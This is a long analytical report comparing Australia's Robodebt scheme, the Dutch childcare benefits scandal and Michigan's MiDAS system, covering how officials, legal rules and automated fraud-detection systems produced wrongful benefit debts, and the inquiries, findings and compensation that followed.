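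The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the Ombudsman determined that the scheme was consistent with legislation, but the Royal Commission thought the Ombudsman's report had avoided the question. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left out a draft passage on legality, and that the Ombudsman's inquiry "did more harm than good". Both departments cited the report to defend the scheme, and the next human services minister, Michael Keenan, said he had relied on it. The officials' deception does not fully explain this failure, because the Ombudsman had seen a minute that mentioned legislation and two conflicting opinions, but still accepted the department's word that the scheme was lawful.

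Wilson's lawyers argued that she received hundreds of emails a day, that March was the busiest part of the budget process, and that she believed Human Services had reworked its proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected these arguments. It found that by 1 March she knew Human Services was automatically averaging the incomes of people who did not respond, a practice her department had judged unlawful in 2015. It concluded that she had intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman by omitting the 2014 advice and approving the false explanation, and that this was serious corrupt conduct.

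The commission thought she feared censure for having let her department "sleep-walk negligently" into accepting the scheme. This motive has little to do with technology or even savings. An official who had approved an unlawful manual scheme could have behaved the same way.

### The consultants' report and the draft legal advice

In early 2017 Campbell hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme's operational problems. By June PwC had almost finished a critical report, which Human Services paid for but never received. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had decided not to accept the report because its contents would have damaged the department's reputation and her own. In 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to complete the report. PwC produced eight documents, but none contained such an instruction.

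Renée Leon, who had not been involved in creating the scheme, succeeded Campbell at Human Services in September 2017. Early in 2018 she read about a tribunal decision by Terry Carney, a law professor, that criticized the scheme. She asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. By Leon's account, Musolino later told her that a decision-maker was entitled to rely on the best evidence available at the time. The Royal Commission considered this explanation plainly inadequate, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to support a debt.

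Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. She sought approval to consult outside lawyers but did not get it. After Carney published an article on the subject in April 2018, Lumley's branch manager, Allyson Essex, came to share her doubts. Essex ordered external advice in July, while acting in a more senior job. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a critical draft on 14 August. Social Services left it in draft, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

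Officials can set aside a draft opinion more easily than a final one because they can treat the question as still open. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Social Services either finalize draft advice within three months or record why it had decided not to.

By 2018 the scheme was no longer saving labour as its designers had promised, because the online system had largely failed and Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to handle enquiries. It had also become clear that the scheme would never achieve the promised savings. But the government kept adding to it, and in June 2018 Keenan approved orders to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure."

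The Royal Commission thought that the focus on savings, numbers and earlier promises meant it was "never an option to stop". This supports the idea that a project is hard to abandon once its savings have been counted in the budget. That seems to explain 2016 and 2017 better than 2018, when officials also had to protect the assurances they had already given.

### How the scheme ended

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took test cases to the Federal Court. Human Services cancelled Masterton's debt before the court could rule. Unlike a first-tier tribunal decision, a Federal Court ruling would be public and hard to limit to one person's case, so the government had to determine whether it could defend averaging.

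In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful without a contested hearing. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid.

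The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Bill Shorten, the government services minister in 2023, put the number of victims at 433,000, which presumably includes people who had not yet paid anything. The New Daily also put the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation.

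The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement, and the claimants' lawyers successfully appealed. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants are to share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the original budget measure was meant to save A$1.2 billion gross.

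Without a change in the law, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced people's benefits. Parliament passed an exemption on 17 September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), and the payments were due before the end of the year (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that funded the class action had gone to the appeals court over the payout.

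The scheme also caused distress that these sums do not measure. The Royal Commission heard from people who felt like criminals because of the scheme, and it knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after receiving debts. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and the Royal Commission's findings are more careful than news reports, which often state that the scheme caused these deaths. The Commission found that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families had named the scheme as a factor.

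In one of these cases, the department had known since 2015 that the man suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. It should have marked him as vulnerable on his file. Its internal investigation checked whether staff had followed procedure but missed this failure. The Royal Commission also found that Campbell and Golightly were preoccupied with distancing the death from the scheme. None of the deaths led either department to review how it raised debts.

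### Why the two inquiries reached different conclusions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had to find out how and why the scheme arose, what harm it did, and how the government handled complaints. It reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations, and in a sealed chapter it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That commission had the narrower task of deciding whether their conduct at particular points in 2015, 2017 and 2018 was corrupt.

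The commission initially decided, in April 2024, to take no action on the referrals. After complaints, its independent inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and recommended the investigation, which began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner. She held private hearings on 35 days and reported in March 2026.

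| Person | Royal Commission (2023) | National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Deliberately set out to mislead cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
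| Kathryn Campbell, Human Services | Knew that the proposal would mislead cabinet; blocked legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

The legal definition of corrupt conduct probably explains the differences better than the standard of proof does. Corrupt conduct involves a breach of public trust, or an effect on the honesty or impartiality of official decisions. Someone who gives poor advice or fails to ask an obvious question may deserve severe criticism without meeting that definition. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decides on the balance of probabilities but requires stronger evidence for more serious allegations, and royal commissions generally work in much the same way.

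The two inquiries also had different evidence. The Royal Commission had so little direct testimony about what happened that it relied heavily on emails and briefs, and it often inferred people's motives from what they must have known. The later investigation found few new documents, but it questioned the six people again.

Halbert's case shows how this could change the result. The Royal Commission found that she misled the Ombudsman's staff at their first meeting by not mentioning the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission pointed out that the meeting was about how to conduct the inquiry, so nobody would have expected her to produce legal advice there. She was not a lawyer and was waiting for the department's lawyers to settle the question. Unlike Wilson, who had taken part in the two departments' dealings in 2015, she had no personal knowledge of what they had agreed, and she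 may have honestly believed the explanation sent on 1 March.

Morrison and the Royal Commission disagreed about what he had understood. The Commission thought he knew that the proposal depended on averaging and should have asked why legislation was no longer considered necessary. It also rejected his evidence that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. Morrison replied in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the NACC's new findings cleared him of misleading cabinet and supported his account of the practice. In a statement quoted by AAP News, he blamed his departments and said that he had "relied upon, and followed" their advice. Officials had removed averaging from the cabinet proposal, which is consistent with his claim, but he had signed a minute warning that legislation was needed.

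None of the six faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. The commission judged that the admissible evidence against Withnell and Wilson was too weak to convict either of them. Both had retired from the public service by the time it reported, according to The Point (2026). The commission made no recommendations because the government had already adopted the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman.

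## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk model inside a harsh recovery system

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded large repayments of childcare benefit from parents, many of whom had made only small mistakes or none at all. Officials decided what parents had to repay, following a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld until 2019. The authority also used a discriminatory algorithm, which accounts from outside the Netherlands often blame for the scandal. This statistical risk model scored applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk, but it only selected applications for officials to check. A separate fixed-rule system calculated and paid the benefit.

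### Payment first, checks later

Dutch parents pay a childcare provider, and the state reimburses part of the cost according to their income. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports reimbursement of up to 96 percent for low-income households and 33.3 percent for high-income households. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020.

A law that took effect on 1 September 2005 put the Dutch tax authority in charge of income-related benefits, and the authority set up a division called Toeslagen ("benefits") to administer them. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is the most detailed account of how Toeslagen chose whom to check. Parents applied for childcare benefits based on their recent or expected circumstances. Toeslagen had to pay an advance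 within eight weeks, before it could check much, and it settled the final amount after the year had ended. The regulator notes that paying first and checking later was a political choice.

Most parents received an automated decision. A computer calculated the benefit from the details a parent entered and posted a draft decision on a website. Once a month it converted the waiting drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments, except for a few that it held back for officials to examine.

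This was convenient for parents, who could hardly start a job and then wait a year for help with the childcare bill. But the authority usually found a wrong estimate or a missing document only after the family had spent the money, so correcting the mistake left the family with a debt. The longer the authority took to find the mistake, the larger the debt became.

### A fraud policy that had to pay for itself

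From 2011 the government put more emphasis on fighting benefit fraud. In 2013 the public learned of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The group then gave them some cash and took them home.

The fraud worked because the authority paid quickly and checked later. The government kept the fast advances and looked harder for suspicious claims, rather than slowing payments for everyone. In the same year, the authority began using the risk model and formed a team to investigate organised fraud. It had hundreds of thousands of automated payments and few people to check them, so it needed a way to choose cases, and a scoring system was an obvious candidate.

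Citing the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, Amnesty International reports that the authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. In March 2020, the newspaper *Trouw* reported in a headline that the authority had decided in advance how much fighting fraud should bring in. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

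This requirement resembled the savings target behind Robodebt but was more modest. It gave managers a reason to prefer recovering money to clearing parents, because clearing a parent used staff time and brought in nothing. The evidence that it changed decisions is weaker than the Australian emails, since it consists only of the funding rule and a reasonable inference about its effect on the people working under it.

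### How the risk model chose applications

The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that the model was meant to catch errors while the authority was still paying advances, so that parents would not face large repayments later. That aim is sensible, because a parent who learns of a mistake in February owes much less than one who learns of it the following year.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model worked as follows:

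1. Staff supplied examples of past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect, and the software learned which features distinguished them.
2. This training produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, each with a number of points. One was the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.
3. Every month the software applied the scorecard to all new applications and changes, and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. An application needed to match several indicators to score highly.
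4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. Toeslagen described the rule slightly differently to the National Ombudsman, saying that it checked in principle everything above 0.8 and added the highest scores below that.
5. An official examined the application, sometimes by looking only at the data and sometimes by telephoning the parent, asking for documents or inviting the parent to an office. The authority could hold back the new payment in the meantime.
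6. The official then approved the application, in full or in part, or refused it.

The model, which the authority called "self-learning", changed only when staff retrained it from time to time. Between retrainings, they used a fixed scorecard. The regulator obtained eight of these scorecards, dated from March 2016 to April 2019.

The officials who checked the applications never learned which indicators had produced a score. The authority confirmed in writing that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". Amnesty International calls the model a black box, and it was one for these officials and for parents. The secrecy came from how the authority organised the work and had little to do with the mathematics, since a card with a few dozen lines is fairly easy to read for a statistical model. Someone at the authority could have told the official that an application scored highly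 because, say, the nursery was 60 kilometres from the family's home, and a telephone call might have settled the matter.

Without a stated reason, an official had no specific suspicion to test and could easily end up asking for every document the parent had. Amnesty found that when parents asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing, the authority often did not answer.

### Nationality as an indicator

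Records show that the model used nationality from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The authority says this began in 2013, but it kept no documentation of the earlier training. On the May 2018 scorecard, nationality either added 8 points or subtracted 1. The director of Toeslagen said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could never produce a high score alone.

The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The regulator found no sign in the scorecards that dual nationality raised the score, though news reports sometimes suggest it did. The authority did look at dual nationality in its separate fraud investigations.

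Nationality has some bearing on eligibility for the benefit, because applicants who are not Dutch must be living in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, or for whether EU citizens had registered with a Dutch municipality, as their entitlement required. It used nationality as a crude substitute for these conditions, which the benefits authority could have checked directly. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and also discriminatory.

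The authority removed the indicator almost two years before the regulator published its findings, because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The authority attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced the number of incorrect applications. It might well have kept the indicator if it had still helped predict errors.

The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, and it seems right. A model that gives different points to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all non-Dutch applicants alike.

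The training examples may explain the nationality indicator, though this has not been established. If officials had checked foreign parents more thoroughly in the past, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned that foreign parents make more errors. The training also sorted applications into correct and incorrect, so the model learned to find mistakes of any kind and could not distinguish a forged contract from an unsigned one. Neither a high score nor an error found afterwards was evidence of fraud.

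### The share of low-income households

In 2021 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that 82.3 percent of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes below €20,000. According to Ogden's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, the tax authority admitted that people with low incomes were more likely to receive a high score. An internal investigation in March 2021 had found that the model might have been "illegitimate" and "discriminatory". The authority had stopped using it after a report by the consultancy KPMG.

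To judge how far the model singled out poor families, we would need to compare the 82.3 percent with their share of all applicants. But parents generally have to work or study to qualify for the benefit, so probably fewer than four in five applicants had so little income. The state reimburses poorer families at a higher rate, so errors in their applications cost it more, which gives it some financial reason to check them first.

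These families were the least able to cope with a check. A household that normally pays 4 percent of its childcare bill has to pay the other 96 percent itself if the authority suspends the payment. If it cannot, it may lose the childcare place, and the parents may then be unable to work.

### Investigations that people started

Many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. The Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team formed in 2013, looked for "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud for others. It mostly investigated childcare organisations, including agencies that matched parents with childminders.

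Tips came from municipal health services, the police and other parts of the tax authority. They might concern childminders' incorrect time sheets, incomplete contracts, or several people's accounts being opened from one internet address. Staff then chose what to look for, used ordinary database queries and spreadsheets to collect information on the agency's clients, including their nationalities, and summarised it in a document called a quick scan.

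The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found a July 2013 request form for monthly figures on the nationality of everyone who applied for benefits, intended to help staff notice unusual activity. Nobody can now establish how often staff received these figures, because the employee concerned deleted the results, citing privacy rules. Amnesty International reports that in one case a tip about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

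The authority says it did not use risk scores to choose these group investigations, though staff sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion. In these investigations, parents could lose their benefit because of the agency they used, whatever their own application looked like. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes a nursery in Almere that raised the alarm after the authority stopped payments to half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin.

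The authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. The list, first developed in 2001, did not involve machine learning. It covered taxes as well as benefits and held about 270,000 names, including only some of the parents in the childcare scandal. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), people with Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality could face extra checks, and staff treated gifts to mosques as a sign of possible fraud. The authority stopped using the list in March 2020, when its existence became public.

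### How a small error became a large debt

Parents had to pay their own share of the childcare bill and be able to prove it. The authority read the law to mean that it could reclaim the entire benefit if a parent had not met every condition. A missing signature on the contract with the provider was enough, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share.

Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €18,000 a year, and each fails to pay €500 of its own share. The low-income family receives the 96 percent rate, and the high-income family receives 33.3 percent.

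| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €17,280 | €5,994 |
| Family's own share | €720 | €12,006 |
| Repayment if the benefit falls in proportion | €480 | €167 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €17,280 | €5,994 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes both debts 36 times larger than a proportionate reduction would. The poorer family also owes almost three times as much as the richer one for the same mistake.

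Another rule made the debt harder to repay. Parents could normally ask to pay in instalments, but not if the authority had recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them. Amnesty International found that the authority recorded this by default for people labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked their intent. Both families in the example would be over the €3,000 limit. The authority used this threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

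This threshold deserves at least as much attention as the risk model. An official could apply it from memory, yet it decided guilt outright, whereas the model passed each case to a person who could approve it. Staff also had a common motive for delegation, which was to clear a backlog of cases.

Parents who appealed against the all-or-nothing rule usually lost. The highest court for these cases, part of the Council of State, accepted the rule for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to what the parent had failed to pay, and had to consider the consequences of recovering the money. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

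Unlike the Australian government, the Dutch authority did not need to avoid a binding judgment, because the country's highest administrative court had approved its most damaging rule. If a cautious official had asked a lawyer in 2015 whether the authority could reclaim everything, the lawyer would probably have said yes.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International calls the risk model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal, and argues that it amounted to racial profiling and left parents unable to defend themselves. Other accounts put far more weight on the law and on politicians' demands for a tough line. The Dutch journalist Jesse Frederik took this view in a 2020 article in *De Correspondent* about "tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators".

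A rough calculation supports the emphasis on law and policy. If the model selected 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it selected 8,400. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Even if each selection concerned a different parent and all of them suffered an injustice, the model would account for less than a fifth of the total. Some parents were probably recognised in error. The newspaper *NRC* puts their number at roughly 20,000, and excluding them raises the upper limit to about 35 percent.

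The real share must be well below these limits, because many checks would have ended in approval or found a genuine error. The estimate depends on the figure of 100 a month, which may have varied. One check could also have led the authority to reopen a parent's benefits for other years. But these uncertainties would have to be very large for the model to be the main way parents got into trouble.

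The nationality indicator affected fewer people still. The model selected 100 applications a month, or about 3,100 over the period when records show it used nationality, and the indicator can have made the difference for only some of them. The discrimination was a serious wrong to the people it affected. But removing the indicator would mainly have changed which parents were harmed, rather than how many, because other applications would have moved into the top 100 and those parents would have faced the same officials and the same all-or-nothing rule.

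Changing the recovery rule would have made a much larger difference than removing the model. If repayments had been proportionate, a parent flagged by the model might have faced a delayed payment, some paperwork and a debt of a few hundred euros. The group investigations and year-end checks would have continued under the harsh rule even without the model. The authority had also used other systems to select applications before 2013.

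Automation probably contributed more to the scandal through the payment system than through the risk model. It let a few officials pay hundreds of thousands of households quickly, which made it practical to pay first and check later. Checking later turned ordinary mistakes into debts. The designers had meant to help parents, and with a milder recovery rule the system might have worked reasonably well.

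### The warnings

The authority and its ministers had many chances to notice the problem:

- In 2013 the National Ombudsman of the time said that there was less benefit fraud than the government claimed.
- In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble. They were the Court of Audit, the Ombudsman, the Scientific Council for Government Policy and the Council of Public Health and Society.
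- In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at Toeslagen, advised in a memo that the division had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.
- In August 2017 the Ombudsman published a report on 232 families, criticising the authority's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh.

The 232 families had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, represented many of them and noticed a pattern in their cases. In 2016 the agency discovered that the authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to Nextens.

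The data protection regulator received a tip about this in April 2017 and a similar one in July. The tax authority replied that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to decide whom to check. In April 2019, the director of Toeslagen acknowledged that both statements were inaccurate.

The Ombudsman helped to expose the false statements almost by accident. In February 2018 the office opened an inquiry into the authority's risk profiles, but it dropped the inquiry that December. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained documents that the authority had sent to the Ombudsman, and these showed that the benefits system still contained data on dual nationality. On 25 April 2019 inspectors visited the authority and saw a person recorded on screen as both Dutch and Turkish. In January 2020 the system still held such data on 110,000 Dutch citizens, six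 years after the national population register had stopped recording it.

The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said that the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. This is hard to reconcile with Frederik's phrase "no perpetrators", because even if nobody planned the injustice, officials gave a regulator false information about it.

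From 2018, journalists, mainly Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws, brought the affair to wide public attention. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, kept questioning ministers and asking for documents. Without their persistence, the affair might have gone no further than the Ombudsman's report criticizing how the authority had treated 232 families.

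### The resignation, the inquiries and the fines

An official advisory committee reported in 2019 and 2020 that the authority had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them. In July 2020 the House of Representatives set up its own inquiry. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it.

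The government resigned on 15 January 2021. It also admitted that the authority had been more likely to investigate parents with dual or non-Dutch nationality. An election was due only two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next government.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry examined several decades of government policy on fraud. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all failed to protect citizens, and warned that it could happen again. Neither inquiry treated the scandal as mainly a failure of technology.

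The regulator first fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality data. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the authority should have deleted the records of dual nationality in January 2014. In April 2022, the regulator fined the authority another €3.7 million over the blacklist. The finance ministry paid the second fine into the treasury, so the money stayed within the state. A spokesman for the regulator told the broadcaster NOS that fines show what is and is not allowed.

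The regulator originally asked whether the authority had also broken Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions. The violations it reported concerned the lawfulness and fairness of using nationality data and did not depend on whether an official had reviewed the case. Amnesty International called for a public register of government algorithms, which the Netherlands has since set up.

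### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. Applicants who pass a quick initial test receive the €30,000. A full assessment of their files follows, which can increase the amount. Parents can then claim for further damage, such as lost income or illness.

The government gave figures on compensation in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026), its answers to questions from parliament's finance committee. About 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. These payments made up just over €1.7 billion of the roughly €6.9 billion spent on the whole operation by the end of 2025. The rest included help with debts, other schemes and running costs. The government has made €11.6 billion available in total.

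Many parents have waited years. Courts ordered the compensation office to decide by a fixed date in 17,937 cases, and it missed the date in 14,083 of them. At the end of 2025 it had 8,703 objections to deal with. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage, and the office and its partners had settled 3,300 of those claims.

A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, a member of the Dutch royal family, now handles much of this work. In September it was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister responsible. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October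 that the government was likely to miss its target and that another year would cost about €200 million.

The quick test has made mistakes in both directions. It rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. In June 2026 *NRC* reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 others. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these wrongful recognitions, and that the mistakes had delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the compensation back.

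In this case, a government promised quick results, weakened a check to deliver them and ignored the staff who objected, much as governments have done with automated systems. But software was not at fault, and the government was trying to be generous to claimants. Political pressure for speed can evidently damage safeguards even without a modernization programme.

The number of people entitled to compensation may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

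## Automated fraud findings in Michigan and benefit cancellations in Telangana

Michigan's unemployment agency and the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, also automated checks on people who claimed benefits. For almost two years, Michigan let a new computer system find people guilty of fraud, often without an official reviewing the case. Telangana cancelled nearly two million food cards during a period when it began using computers to match households to government records. Michigan's system applied fixed rules, while Telangana's used machine learning to work out which records belonged to the same person and formally left the final decision to officials.

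### A new system for an agency with fewer staff

In August 2011 Michigan hired the software company FAST Enterprises to replace the 30-year-old mainframe at its Unemployment Insurance Agency. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists the system's goals, including better customer service, more accurate data and tighter security. The agency also wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the federal appeals court opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The project's leader ran the agency's Office of Technology and Modernization.

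The agency lost about a third of its staff while the project was under way. WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) reported that up to 400 of roughly 1,200 workers would be laid off that August and September. The state attributed the layoffs to reduced federal funding, not to automation. The federal government pays for the administration of unemployment benefits and pays less when claims fall, and Michigan's caseload had halved since 2009. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that about half of the states faced similar reductions. Michigan had signed the contract with FAST a year earlier, so the layoffs cannot explain the decision to automate.

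The layoffs made an already bad telephone service harder to fix. Wyant (2012) reported for Michigan Radio that in August 2012, before most of the layoffs took effect, the agency answered fewer than 10 percent of more than a million calls.

### How an unanswered form became fraud

Five claimants later sued FAST, the consultancy CSG Government Solutions and several agency officials. The most detailed description of the process comes from a December 2020 ruling in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*:

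1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with wage records from employers, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Claimants had 14 days to answer on paper and 10 days online.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
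4. It issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with the higher rate for larger sums. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

An overpayment counts as fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive, and MiDAS had no means of determining intent. It followed chains of if-then rules that the agency called logic trees. The District Court described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Officials sometimes made the decision themselves, but they used the same logic trees. The companies argued that this human involvement defeated the lawsuit. The judge replied that the rules compelled the result no matter who applied them.

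MiDAS could also create the discrepancy in the first place. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and an earlier ruling by the same District Court describes how the agency "spread" a quarter's income over its weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Hardly any casual worker earns the same amount to the cent for three months. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 a week:

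362 × 13 = 4,706

It then added a penalty of $18,824, four times as much. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the case does not establish what she actually earned each week.

As in Robodebt, the averaged figure stood unless the claimant disproved it. Robodebt's penalty was at most 10 percent of the debt, while Michigan's could reach 400 percent and came with a finding of dishonesty.

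### The advice the agency took and the advice it left

CSG advised the agency on detecting fraud and managed the MiDAS project. It recommended averaging earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible records. It also urged the agency to reverse a "culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants.

But CSG recommended only partial automation, in which the computer would propose a decision and an examiner would review it, although an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the questionnaire to state plainly that it concerned fraud, that answering was mandatory, and how much money was at stake. The agency's new form stated none of this, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

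The agency could therefore have used a slower design with a human check, but chose to omit the check. Unlike the Australian emails, the court records do not show officials giving savings or a deadline as the reason.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency until 2011, testified that he recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In a 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the record did not make clear which director had received this advice. Geskey had never reviewed whether the averaging was lawful.

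Federal rules already required an agency employee to establish the facts and decide whether a claimant was eligible. In September 2015 an official at the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system could not determine fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, replied that her staff had searched the manuals for hours without finding any such limit. The department formally found a violation that November. By then the agency had stopped letting the system determine fraud, though it still disputed that federal rules forbade this.

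### Why notice and appeal failed

Many claimants did not know they had anything to answer. The agency posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming months or years before and had little reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had last received benefits in June 2013, got an email in May 2014 telling her to check her account. A year later, the system issued a fraud finding against her because she had not replied. She said she learned the full amount demanded of her from her credit report, though she also admitted deleting the agency's emails. Other questionnaires went to old addresses. The agency took almost $6,000 from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, while several of its letters to her came back undelivered.

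Replying did not always help, because the system was missing some records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reproduces a *Detroit Free Press* investigation of how the agency moved data from the old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he quit his job, but MiDAS still found fraud. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed "a glitch". The system also could not read some documents claimants faxed to the agency. It was working through cases going back to 2007, for which people were least likely to have kept their own papers.

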